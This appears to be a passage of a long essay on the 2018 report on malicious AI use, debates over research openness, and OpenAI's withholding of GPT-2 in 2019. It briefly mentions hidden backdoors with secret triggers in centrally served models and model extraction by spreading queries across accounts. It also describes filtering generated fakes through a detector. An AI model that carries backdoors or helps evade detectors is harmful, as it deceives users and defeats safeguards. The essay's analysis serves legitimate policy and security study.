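Brundage and colleagues made four recommendations. They asked policymakers to work closely with technical researchers on preventing misuse, and not to impede research unless the benefits justified it. They asked AI researchers to take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, to let the risk of misuse influence what they study, and to warn the people concerned when they foresee a harmful application. They wanted AI research to adopt good practices from fields with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security. Finally, they wanted more kinds of people to join the discussion, including ethicists, businesses and the general public.

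The advice to policymakers and researchers was meant to break a vicious circle that had worried people at the Oxford workshop. Policymakers who do not understand a technology may regulate it badly. Researchers who fear bad rules, lost funding or a damaged reputation may then avoid talking about misuse, which leaves policymakers no better informed.

The authors kept the recommendations general because they wanted to point out ideas worth studying and thought detailed proposals might be unworkable. They named four areas for further research: learning from the cybersecurity community, exploring different "openness models", promoting a culture of responsibility, and developing technological and policy solutions. The work on openness, in which the authors asked whether AI researchers should sometimes withhold or delay their findings for security reasons, mattered most for what OpenAI did next.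 The authors stressed that openness lets researchers build on each other's work, and they did not propose a fixed rule. They noted that researchers who withheld results usually did so for intellectual property reasons, such as the fear that a rival would publish first.

### Degrees of openness

Researchers can publish part of their work and withhold the rest. Some groups release their code without the settings that make it work well, and others describe a system but leave out one crucial step in preparing the data. Brundage and colleagues illustrated this range with a diagram that runs from a vague description of an achievement, through pseudocode (an outline of a program's steps), to source code, trained models and tutorials. The more a researcher publishes, the less skill someone else needs to reproduce the result.

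The diagram is only schematic. This table adds some intermediate steps and the work that remains at each one:

| What the researcher publishes | What someone else still has to do |
| --- | --- |
| A vague description | Work out the method, write the program, gather data, train the model |
| Pseudocode | Write the program, find good settings, gather data, train the model |
| Source code without settings | Find good settings, gather data, train the model |
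| Source code with settings | Gather data, train the model |
| A trained model with a tutorial | Run it |

The diagram groups source code with trained models, but someone who downloads only the source code still has to pay to train the model. This difference became important in 2019 with the staged release of GPT-2, the first large trial of the report's ideas.

The report acknowledged that publishing less also slows research and hinders legitimate users. An outline that an unskilled criminal can't use is probably no use to a student with one old computer either, so publishing less mostly harms honest people with few resources.

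### Risk assessment before publication

Brundage and colleagues suggested that researchers in some sensitive areas could assess the risks of a result before publishing it, by asking what might happen if everyone had the capability, and then decide how much to share. Many computer-security researchers already did this. They often publish a proof of concept, which shows that an attack is possible, but withhold the fully working version.

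The report gives the example of software that imitates a particular person's voice, which a company called Lyrebird was reportedly about to offer as a service. Criminals could use such software for fraud, so publishing it in full might be too risky. But security testers also need it to check whether an organisation would fall for a fake call.

The main weakness of this approach is that it depends on predicting which capabilities people will abuse. The report asked whether anyone can do this with high confidence. It also asked whether formal assessment was premature when few critical systems used AI, and how researchers would come to adopt such assessment without regulation.

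Voluntary restraint can also fail when several laboratories are able to produce the same dangerous result, even if each is fairly careful. If ten laboratories decide independently, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the result to be harmless, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

The harm to science depends on how often researchers withhold their work. Biotechnology researchers restrict very few publications, and the report suggested that a similarly small number in AI might not be a significant concern. If restriction became common, the field would need new institutions. The report described a possible body that would withhold a paper until safeguards were ready while preserving the researchers' claim to have been first. Without that protection, researchers who waited could lose credit to others who published without safeguards.

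### Central access

The report used the term "central access licensing" for letting people use a system through its owner's servers without giving them the underlying code. Companies already sold image recognition this way, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-3 in 2020. The provider can limit how fast each customer uses the system. It can also prohibit malicious uses in its terms and conditions, which gives it legal recourse against customers who break them.

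A provider could also make large attacks unprofitable. Brundage and colleagues compared this to an old anti-spam proposal that would make a sender's computer do a small calculation for every email. An ordinary sender would hardly notice, but a spammer sending millions would need a lot of computing power. In the invented phishing example above, a program earned $2.40 from each personalised message to an ordinary person. A fee of $2.50 per message would turn that into a loss of ten cents. It would make little difference to an attacker who earned $499.90 from each message to an executive, and honest customers would have to pay it too. The authors acknowledged that the email proposal had critics, and cited a 2004 paper co-written by Ben Laurie, who later attended the Oxford workshop.

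Central access is also vulnerable to model extraction, in which an outsider sends a system many queries and uses the answers to build an imitation, without ever seeing the original's weights. The report asked whether limiting queries would help. If an imitation took a million queries and each account could make 1,000 a day, an attacker would need almost three years with one account but only ten days with 100. How well such a limit works therefore depends on how well the provider can tell when many accounts belong to the same person.

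The provider also has to recognise malicious use, which is often hard because a fraudster and a charity may both ask for a persuasive letter. Well-intentioned researchers lose access to the underlying technology too. As computing gets cheaper, more people can build their own version instead of using the provider's.

The report also pointed out that central access concentrates AI in a few organisations, whose managers or employees might misuse it. A provider could hide a backdoor in a system, so that it behaves normally until a secret trigger appears, and customers might never know. Central access should have most troubled the workshop participants who feared concentrated power, but the report did not try to answer their concerns.

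### Sharing within a vetted group

Some AI capabilities might be too dangerous to publish but useful to people who defend computer systems. Brundage and colleagues suggested that developers could share these only with a group of organisations or individuals who meet certain criteria, such as having established security routines or accepting random inspections by each other or by an outside agency. For example, trusted companies could use an AI system that finds software flaws to repair their own products before criminals had a similar tool. If the group concluded that wider release would do no harm, the developer would publish.

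The authors modelled sharing within a vetted group on the information-sharing centres through which companies tell each other about cyberattacks. It would preserve part of the benefit of open publication, since people other than the original developers could look for problems. But the authors left the hardest questions open, including how to judge who is trustworthy and why competitors would trust each other enough to take part. They also observed that large technology companies already gain an advantage from the security information they receive. A vetted group could increase that advantage, especially if its existing members decided who could join.

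### Lessons from security, biology and cryptography

The authors took most of these ideas from other fields. In computer security, for example, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the company responsible before publishing. The two sides may negotiate a period for the company to write a patch and protect its users, and the researcher publishes after that.

Warning a company before publishing works reasonably well for flaws in AI systems, such as a self-driving car that misreads altered road signs, though Brundage and colleagues asked what would count as a patch for an AI system. It works less well for misuse. Someone who builds a convincing voice imitator has not found a flaw in any one product, so there is no single company to warn. Banks might need to stop identifying customers by voice, and families might need to become suspicious of phone calls. Delaying publication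 could give them time to adapt, but no one could say when they were ready.

One of the report's two precedents from biology was a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, on the risks of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The conference promoted a moratorium on some types of experiment, and researchers went on to study better ways of containing modified organisms. The authors cited it as evidence that leading scientists, in this case Paul Berg, can persuade a field to act early. However, the moratorium restricted experiments, while the report's proposals on openness mostly concern what happens after the research is done.

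The other precedent was the debate about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make an organism more dangerous in order to understand a threat. Biologists had argued publicly about how much of this work to disclose, and the authors considered such debate healthy and necessary.

Brundage and colleagues cited cryptography mainly as a warning. Governments had tried to control the export of encryption and network-security tools through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and dual-use goods, and had run into difficulties. Like cryptography, AI consists of algorithms that run on ordinary computers, has many legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. Brundage and colleagues expected governments to turn to similar controls on AI by default, and advised them to avoid such controls or at least to adopt them very cautiously.

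The report also warned against using the risk of misuse as an excuse for withholding more than necessary, for instance when "the real motivation is about corporate competitiveness". It called on any organisation that adopted new publication practices to do so openly and give its reasons, so that others could evaluate them. This safeguard is useful but limited, because a company may have both a sound security reason and a commercial reason for the same decision, and outsiders who cannot examine the system will find it hard to judge how dangerous it is.

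### Press and Parliament

Much of the press coverage focused on the threats. The University of Cambridge had encouraged this by announcing the report as a "clarion call" about a "clear and present danger". SiliconANGLE's *It's true, says new report* (2018) used its headline to warn that AI would go "Black Mirror", after the television series about technology gone wrong. DW's *Researchers warn of malicious use of AI* (2018) began with automated hacking, crashing driverless cars and drones turned into weapons. Simonite's Wired article *Why Artificial Intelligence Researchers Should Be More Paranoid* (2018) called the report's contents a "sometimes lurid laundry list", but drew attention to the moral burden the report placed on researchers.

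Some of the coverage was inaccurate. Vice wrote that 26 leading AI researchers had met in Oxford to discuss malicious uses of superhuman AI. Some of the report's authors were not on the workshop's list of participants, several were specialists in law, war or policy, and the report was mainly about near-term technology. Brundage sounded calmer than the headlines when he told the news agency AFP, in a story carried by SecurityWeek, that whether AI helps or harms in the long run is "largely a product of what humans choose to do".

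The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its findings on 16 April 2018, eight weeks after *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* appeared, according to UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Belfield wrote that the committee's report featured the *Malicious Use* authors' work. The committee recommended that universities and research councils fund AI research only if applicants showed how others might misuse it and what they would do to prevent that. Researchers would then have assessed the risks well before publication, while they could still change the project.

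The UK Government replied on 28 June. UK Research and Innovation, the national funding body, agreed with the recommendation but said its existing ethics and peer-review processes would take the concerns into account. It set no clear new requirement for applicants.

Belfield also reported that the authors had advised several governments, companies and civil-society groups, and that the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, had called for peer reviewers to consider the impact of research. As a co-author, he had an interest in presenting the report as influential, but he did not claim that it had caused the association's call.

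### Objections

Some people who might have objected to restrictions on research had helped write the report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, was one of its publishers. The foundation was particularly concerned that existing computers were too insecure to run important AI systems. Its chief computer scientist, Peter Eckersley, told E-Commerce Times that algorithms would become very good at manipulating people and societies needed "immune systems" against them.

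Kenan Malik, a columnist for the Observer, was more critical. In *Worry less about the march of the robots, more about techno panic* (The Guardian, 2018), he accepted that the report was more serious than apocalyptic warnings about AI, but thought it lacked perspective. He argued that if a cleaning robot can carry a bomb into a finance ministry, so can a person, and that the real failure is not checking for explosives. He added that the authorities had spent two decades worrying about terrorists with advanced weapons, while actual terrorists drove cars into crowds.

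Malik was right that simple attacks often suffice, but with a robot the attacker no longer has to be in the building. Brundage and colleagues argued that criminals and terrorists eventually adopt general-purpose technologies such as electricity and software because using them becomes easier than avoiding them. That is a reason to expect AI attacks at some point, but not specifically within five years.

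The report described many of the concerns about cyberattacks as "hypothetical". It proposed testing them through red teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, to learn which attacks worked in practice and how much skill they required. This was a good answer to the charge of speculation, but also an admission that the warnings had come before most of the tests.

Malik made a similar argument about fake video. Photoshop had existed for about 30 years, people had learned to be sceptical of photographs, and manipulated images rarely played a part in fake news. He thought fake news spreads mainly because societies are fragmented and people accept stories that suit them. The report's authors could accept much of this, since they expected general distrust to do harm even if the fakes persuaded nobody.

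Malik's most important objection was to the remedies. He feared that people would accept more state surveillance to keep AI safe, or agree that only a select few individuals and institutions should see certain research. The report had presented selective sharing as a question for study and emphasized the benefits of openness. That answers the charge that it favored secrecy in general, but it does not settle who should choose the select few, and Malik's doubt about that was reasonable.

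Alan Smeaton, a professor at Dublin City University, raised a different objection. In Silicon Republic's *State surveillance and automated warfare* (2018), he called the report valuable and timely, but said that nobody could regulate the uses of AI because nobody can anticipate them. He also thought the report failed to distinguish between what governments could and could not regulate about the future use of personal data. His point about prediction counts heavily against risk assessment before publication, which requires a forecast. It counts less against central access, because a provider can wait until misuse appears and then change its rules or close an account, which a developer cannot do after publishing the weights.

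### OpenAI's Charter

In its post about the report, OpenAI had already listed risk assessment before publication and selective sharing with trusted organisations among the possible solutions. In April 2018 it went further and made a general statement about its own future conduct.

OpenAI published a Charter that month, setting out how it would pursue artificial general intelligence, which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter said that OpenAI published most of its AI research at the time, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. This was a marked change from the founders' promise of openness in December 2015.

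The statement partly met the report's demand for transparency, because OpenAI gave a reason for secrecy before it had a particular system to withhold. But OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how the technology affected society. A laboratory that wants to stay ahead has a competitive reason to publish less, whatever its concerns about safety. OpenAI did not specify in the Charter what evidence of danger would justify withholding research, or who would check its judgement.

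## What OpenAI withheld in February 2019, and its reasons

On 14 February 2019, ten months after publishing its Charter, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications*, and declined to release the full model.

### How GPT-2 worked and how well it wrote

GPT-2 is a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word of a text from all the words before it. The technical paper that accompanied the post, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), expresses the probability of a passage as the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each given the pieces before it. If the model gives three successive words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, it gives the whole phrase a probability of 0.01. Training raises these probabilities for text that people wrote. When GPT-2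 writes, it picks at random from the most likely next words, so the same prompt produces a different continuation each time.

The training text came from the web. Much of the web is unintelligible, so Radford and colleagues relied on users of Reddit, a discussion site, to filter it. They kept only pages whose links on Reddit had earned at least three points from other users. After removing duplicates, they had about 8 million pages, or 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-2 was largely a scaled-up version of GPT, OpenAI's model of the year before, with more than ten times as many parameters and more than ten times as much training data.

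GPT-2 broke several records on tests for which it had no special training. In LAMBADA, a program has to supply the last word of a passage. GPT-2 got 63.24 per cent right, while the previous record was 59.23 per cent and people get more than 95 per cent. The Winograd Schema Challenge tests whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. In a typical question, the program has to decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase in "The trophy does not fit into the suitcase because it is too big." GPT-2 scored 70.70 per cent, while the previous record was 63.7 per cent and people score at least 92 per cent.

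These two records were less decisive than they look. The Winograd test has only 273 questions, and GPT-2 beat the previous record by 19. On LAMBADA it first scored 52.66 per cent, and it beat the record only after Radford and colleagues filtered out very common words that seldom end a sentence. The previous record-holder also had an advantage, because it chose only among words that appeared in the passage.

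GPT-2 did badly on more practical tasks. Its summaries of news articles scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. It answered 4.1 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly, while systems that could look things up answered 30 to 50 per cent. Radford and colleagues called its performance without further training "still far from use-able".

Even an unreliable program like GPT-2 could be useful for deception, which requires less accuracy than honest work. GPT-2's summaries often confused details such as how many cars were in a crash. That mistake ruins a summary, but it doesn't matter in a story about an invented crash.

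In the best-known sample, GPT-2 continued a two-sentence prompt about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. It produced a plausible news story featuring a biologist from the University of La Paz, but gave the unicorns four horns. Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, reported that the sample took ten attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that it chose its samples by hand, but thought them fairly representative. It estimated that GPT-2 wrote something reasonable about half the time on subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and did worse on technical ones. The program sometimes repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly or described fires burning under water.

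These failure rates affect how much work misuse takes. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator*, a Guardian journalist reported that GPT-2 wrote a fake news article in 15 seconds. At that speed, a propagandist in 2019 could have generated ten attempts in two and a half minutes, avoiding most of the work of writing, but would still have had to read all ten and choose one.

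By 2026, language models could finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day. Training a model of GPT-2's class already cost only about $20 in 2024, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

### What was public and what was not

OpenAI had trained four models of different sizes. On 14 February it released the smallest, the code for generating text with it, and the technical paper. It withheld the three larger models, the training data and the training code.

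Anyone who wanted the full model therefore had to gather the web pages, write a training program and pay for the computing. Radford and colleagues made this easier by explaining in their paper how they had selected pages through Reddit and by giving the dimensions of each model. They left out some settings they had tuned by hand, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters.

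Sharing a model lets other scientists check whether it performs as its makers report, according to Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. Without the weights, scientists outside OpenAI could not check GPT-2's record results in this way.

Radford and colleagues used "GPT-2" only for the largest of the four models, but OpenAI later used the name for all of them. Early documents call the smallest model 117M, for 117 million parameters. Later ones call it 124M because OpenAI's original counts "were wrong due to an error", as it explained in a later version of the notes that accompany its code. OpenAI's November 2019 report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), uses the corrected figures and rounds the largest to 1.5 billion. The developer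 RubbaBoy's *gpt-2*, a modified copy of OpenAI's code, lists the largest model as 1558M.

| First count (millions) | Corrected count (millions) | Width | LAMBADA accuracy | Released on 14 February 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 117 | 124 | 768 | 45.99% | Yes |
| 345 | 355 | 1,024 | 55.48% | No |
| 762 | 774 | 1,280 | 60.12% | No |
| 1,542 | 1,558 | 1,600 | 63.24% | No |

OpenAI did not say what the error was, but judging from the figures, someone probably counted with the wrong vocabulary. A language model stores a list of numbers for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, and the length of each list is the model's width. In all four cases the undercount is between 9,000 and 10,000 times the width. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries and the original GPT's had about 40,000, so using the old vocabulary would produce an undercount of about this size.

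The public model was about 8 per cent of the size of the full one, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). It was no larger than the original GPT, which OpenAI had described in 2018, so OpenAI withheld everything that the increase in scale had added.

### OpenAI's argument for waiting

OpenAI named four ways people might misuse models like GPT-2: generating misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing. It presented these as uses it could imagine and published no measurements of how well GPT-2 performed any of them.

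OpenAI's staff had tested the model informally, and Jack Clark, its policy director, said in MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) that they had quickly found it easy to produce "malicious-esque content". He was mainly worried that people could use the technology for disinformation or propaganda if it matured, which he thought would take one or two years, and he said OpenAI was "trying to get ahead of this".

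OpenAI's argument was largely about cost, like the 2018 report's argument about phishing. OpenAI wrote that text generators, together with earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video, were making it cheaper to produce fake content and run disinformation campaigns. Fine-tuning could make the output more useful. After training GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, OpenAI could ask it for a review with a specific star rating and product category. Brundage told 80,000 Hours that GPT-2 was impressive for its speed and scale as well as its coherence.

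OpenAI conceded that other researchers could reproduce and publish its results. It argued that withholding the model would initially limit how many organisations could do so, and would give AI researchers more time to discuss the consequences. This modest claim is reasonable up to a point, since training a model of this size in early 2019 took skill and money that most spammers did not have. However, the benefit would last only until someone else published a similar model, and OpenAI could not control when that happened. A government with its own AI researchers would hardly be delayed.

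OpenAI did not think keeping the method secret as well would solve this. It wrote that the techniques behind GPT-2 were central to AI research in general, so nobody could control them without slowing the whole field. It also asked governments to do more to monitor the spread and effects of AI, and suggested in a footnote that politicians might consider penalties for misusing such systems.

OpenAI called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, that term means warning a company before publishing a flaw in its product, but there was no single company to warn about GPT-2, as with the voice imitator in the 2018 report. OpenAI also gave "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale" as its reason for withholding the model. Deception and abuse are misuse, but a model can produce biased language for a user who means no harm. A delay meant to keep the model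 from malicious people does little about that.

OpenAI wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" but believed that AI researchers would eventually have to settle when to publish research and when to withhold it. It hoped the decision would serve as a case study. It did not specify what outcome would count as failure, so it would be hard to judge afterwards whether the delay had worked.

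OpenAI also did not promise to release the larger models, and committed only to discussing its strategy publicly again in six months. Solaiman and colleagues later described February as the first step of a staged release. OpenAI introduced that term in May, when it published the second model, so it had not announced the nine-month schedule at the start.

### The same people as in 2018

Six of the 26 people who wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had some part in what OpenAI published that day. Dario Amodei, Clark and Brundage were among the seven people who wrote the announcement. Allan Dafoe and the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof commented on drafts of it, and Jacob Steinhardt commented on the technical paper.

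OpenAI's reasoning also overlapped with that of "Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", which had predicted both machine-written news and automated phishing. OpenAI cited biotechnology and computer security as precedents, two fields the report had held up as models. The advice OpenAI followed most closely was to be open about any restriction and the reasons for it. Amanda Askell, a colleague of Brundage and Clark, told 80,000 Hours that explaining the decision let people who disagreed with it see how OpenAI had reached it.

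OpenAI followed other parts of the report less fully. It did not announce any sharing with selected partners until May, and in February it offered only Clark's informal observations instead of the red teaming that the report had proposed.

In the post, OpenAI quoted its Charter as foreshadowing the decision and did not quote the report. But the report and the post share authors and arguments, so the report very likely influenced the decision. MIT Technology Review made the connection on the day of the post, noting that OpenAI had been involved in the report.

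### "Too dangerous to release"

OpenAI had told selected journalists about GPT-2 in advance, under embargo. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, about half of the email they received described the system, and the other half discussed the ethics of releasing such systems. OpenAI also let some of them try the full model.

OpenAI drew attention to the danger deliberately. Clark told 80,000 Hours that most companies whose lawn mower sometimes dripped oil on the grass would not open their publicity with the leak, but that OpenAI had done roughly the equivalent. He knew journalists thought the risks of AI got too little coverage, and hoped that giving them a way to write about those risks would lead to a better discussion.

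Press coverage was less careful than OpenAI's own wording. Tom Simonite, who had covered the 2018 report for Wired, wrote an article headlined "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". A critical essay on Zeus News mentioned this headline and faulted other outlets for paraphrasing the first stories until nearly every news site had a version.

As the story spread, news outlets began attributing the judgement that GPT-2 was too dangerous to OpenAI itself. Cockburn did so in the headline and opening sentence of an Independent article on 15 February. The OpenAI statements quoted in the article express "concerns" about what people might do with large language models, but none call GPT-2 too dangerous. Gizmodo also reported in its headline that OpenAI claimed its generator was "Too Dangerous to Release", but the story described only worries about abuse. It added that the researchers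 had decided to "pump the brakes on the research", although OpenAI had announced no pause in research.

Other outlets did not say who had judged the system too dangerous to release. TechRadar titled its story *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release*, but wrote more accurately in the first sentence that the system "could be dangerous in the wrong hands". On 17 February, TechCrunch ran a headline calling the program so good that "it's considered too dangerous to release", as Bailey recorded in the blog post *OpenAI Built a Text Generator So Good*. KSL's *This AI is so good at writing* was more restrained. It quoted OpenAI's phrase, "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and mentioned that researchers could use a smaller version.

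OpenAI's representatives later objected to the phrase. According to The Next Web, they said OpenAI had been unsure that the model was safe, and had not meant journalists to think it knew the model was dangerous. They also said its concern was with text generators in general more than with GPT-2. The first claim agrees with the announcement, in which OpenAI plainly stated its uncertainty. The second is less convincing, because OpenAI withheld these particular weights while publishing a smaller model of the same kind, and in May it wrote that the risk of misuse was substantially higher for the full model than for the second-smallest. A fair summary would have been "too risky to release yet, in our uncertain opinion", but the headlines left out the uncertainty and the "yet".

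When OpenAI released the full model in November, Sophos' *AI wordsmith too dangerous to be released has been released* (2019) reported as fact that the model's creators had "initially deemed" it too dangerous.

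## The dispute over withholding GPT-2

Many AI researchers blamed OpenAI more than they blamed journalists for the headlines calling GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Over the following months, the debate shifted from OpenAI's motives to whether anyone could keep such a model from spreading. A few students and recent graduates tested this by building copies.

### Danger and publicity

Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI on Twitter of using the danger as clickbait. François Chollet, who created the popular programming library Keras, considered the announcement an irresponsible publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society* (2019).

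Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University agreed that programs that write realistic text posed some risk, and had thought so since 2015, when he trained one to imitate individual product reviewers. But he saw GPT-2 as ordinary progress that dozens of other laboratories could have made within a month or two. In a passage that Shevlane quotes, he found the decision to withhold it puzzling because OpenAI seemed to presume that OpenAI was "somehow special". Lipton allowed that OpenAI's staff might be sincerely worried, but he thought they had a history of using the press to promote immature work, and that a publicity campaign was a poor way to start a serious discussion of misuse.

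GPT-2's lead over other models depended on the test. Researchers score language models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses among at each step, so a lower score is better. On a set of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 17.5 and the previous best model 18.3. One researcher joked on Twitter that this difference of 0.8 had made GPT-2 dangerous.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered this kind of criticism in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He pointed out that the older model had trained specifically on those Wikipedia articles and GPT-2 had not. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a program can use a whole passage to guess its last word, perplexity had fallen from 99 to 8.6, while people score between 1 and 2. LAMBADA is the more relevant test for misuse because a fake article has to stay on its subject,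 though neither score measures whether anybody would believe the article.

Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student and former OpenAI intern, was unusually frank about OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, Lowe (2019) wrote that OpenAI plainly wanted press coverage and, as a non-profit, could expect more donations from it. Outsiders could not know whether this was the main motive. Lowe trusted OpenAI's staff because he knew many of them, but readers who don't know them can't rely on that reason. He added that the problem OpenAI had raised would still deserve attention even if greed or hype had driven the decision.

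In a later interview with Shevlane, a senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled using GPT-2 around the end of 2018 to write fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and being startled by how good it had become. Colleagues had already warned against releasing the model before the American elections of November 2018. Cameron also said that withholding it was partly "a symbolic thing". In January 2019, Google researchers had described a related system and listed writing realistic long articles among its exciting uses. Cameron and others concluded that the subject was about to become public and that OpenAI should try to frame it first.

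The critics were right that OpenAI wanted attention, but it wanted attention for an argument about publication. By Cameron's account, its staff were worried before any journalist had seen the model, though this is one insider's recollection, given after the criticism. According to Shevlane, other researchers readily took OpenAI's warning as a boast because calling a model newly dangerous implies that it can do something new, and because university researchers already resented how much credit company laboratories got through better publicity.

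### Who would gain what

Computer security specialists usually start from a threat model, an account of who might attack, what they want and what a new tool would add to their abilities. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had helped publish the 2018 report, complained that OpenAI had offered only a bullet-point list of risks. Without an analysis or access to the model, outsiders could not check the risks or work on reducing them. The EFF also objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure", because security researchers who use it mean to publish eventually and OpenAI had given no date.

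OpenAI's sympathisers offered their own examples of how GPT-2 could be misused. Lowe said unlimited human-quality text would help people who could not afford to hire thousands of writers for a disinformation campaign, and would let governments that already hired them do far more. Zelikman thought the most worrying use was astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. When the US communications regulator was considering whether to drop its net neutrality rules, somebody flooded it with fake comments in favour of dropping them, but the near-identical wording revealed that the comments were fake. A program like GPT-2 could word every comment differently. Comments are also short, so its tendency to become incoherent would matter less than in a news article.

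These sketches showed a weakness in the case for withholding the weights. Zelikman conceded that the governments and large corporations with the most to gain could pay for their own version, so withholding them would mainly hinder smaller operators, such as spammers.

By November, Solaiman and colleagues had sorted potential attackers into three tiers: people with little skill or money, people able to build a malicious product such as a spam tool, and well-funded groups, such as state-sponsored ones. They admitted that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to countering the well-funded groups. This was much closer to a threat model, but the EFF was right that OpenAI had announced its decision nine months earlier without one.

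### Researchers without money

Besides her charge of clickbait, Anandkumar argued in a podcast discussion reported by VentureBeat that withholding the model would hurt students and academics with the fewest resources, especially in marginalised communities, and do little to stop malicious people from reproducing it.

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai and had helped develop some of the techniques behind such models, estimated the cost of a copy in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He assumed that the full model needed ten times the computing of its predecessor, which had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors. Renting 80 processors for a month would cost about $50,000, and trial and error might double that. A patient group could instead buy eight processors for about $20,000 in all and wait ten months.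 Most organisations that did AI research already owned that many, but a small one could not spend $100,000 on a single experiment.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) was more worried about the example OpenAI set by withholding the full model. Companies already have commercial reasons to keep their data and code private, and the expectation of openness discourages this. If a respected non-profit ignored that expectation, companies could feel free to do the same. The EFF asked OpenAI to at least give academics the full model.

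OpenAI's Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage replied in the podcast that they were considering a programme for vetted researchers. OpenAI formed partnerships with only four institutions, all American, after what Solaiman and colleagues called extensive negotiation. For the first months, journalists had seen more of the full model than academics who wanted to study how to detect its output. Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, supported the decision but said he was sad about the tinkerers who could have built something on GPT-2.

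This objection is hard to answer, because withholding the model certainly hurt honest researchers and may not have protected anyone. But the withholding lasted only nine months, and some people with no money got around it.

### Do defenders need the weights?

Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online AI magazine The Gradient, argued that openness was itself the defence. His article *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. He argued that a deceptive technology, unlike a bomb, loses most of its power once people know what it can do. Stalin could deceive people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few knew that this was possible. Zhang contrasted this with Photoshop, an example Malik had also used against the 2018 report. He concluded that OpenAI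 should make GPT-2's abilities as widely known as it could, and that people would learn more from things built on an open model than from a research blog.

Zelikman replied that people had always communicated mainly through written and spoken language, not photographs. Distrusting text also does more harm than distrusting photographs. Someone who suspects a photograph can ignore it and lose little, but a forum on which half the comments may be fake is hardly usable. The remedies Zelikman could think of, such as verifying every user's identity or trusting only people one knows, would each destroy something valuable about the internet.

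Zhang and Zelikman disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date if it believed GPT-2 was that dangerous. Zelikman accepted that OpenAI should share the model with some non-profit institutions under contract.

Rowan Zellers and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, had experimental evidence that a strong generator helps defenders. In May 2019 they announced GROVER, a language model that writes fake news, which they built to study this kind of attack before anyone carried it out. A user gives GROVER a website to imitate, a date and a headline, and it writes the article, then invents an author and, if asked, a better headline.

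Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues then tested how well programs could tell GROVER's articles from real ones when trained on 5,000 of the fakes and as much real news as they needed. They reported in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* that the best other detectors were right 73 per cent of the time, while GROVER itself was right 92 per cent of the time. They explained that a generator leaves traces of how it picks words. If it picks freely, small errors accumulate and the text becomes unlike anything a person would write. If it avoids unlikely words to prevent this, the text contains too few of them, and a model that has learned the same probabilities is good at detecting the shortage.

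Zellers's *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019) concluded that research on defences requires publishing possibly dangerous models. GROVER could identify 96 per cent of GPT-2's news articles as fake without having trained on any. Zellers doubted that querying a model on its owner's servers could provide the same benefit, because the access would be either too limited for research or generous enough for attackers too.

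Zellers and his colleagues were more cautious than this argument. They published the code and the two smaller versions, but made researchers apply for the largest, GROVER-Mega, and gave it to more than 30 teams. This suggests that defenders can have a model without everyone having it, although Zellers complained that vetting took a lot of time and that his team had made up the rules alone. The paper also reported that GROVER could still detect text from much larger generators, which weakens the case for publishing the largest model. An attacker who downloads a detector can also run each fake through it and post only those that pass. GROVER is therefore good evidence for sharing strong models with defenders, but much weaker evidence for publishing them.

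### Connor Leahy's copy

If anyone could rebuild GPT-2 within weeks, it hardly mattered whether the other objections were sound. OpenAI had conceded from the start that others could rebuild it. An assistant professor at New York University told reporters that one person with enough computing power would need a month or two to do so.

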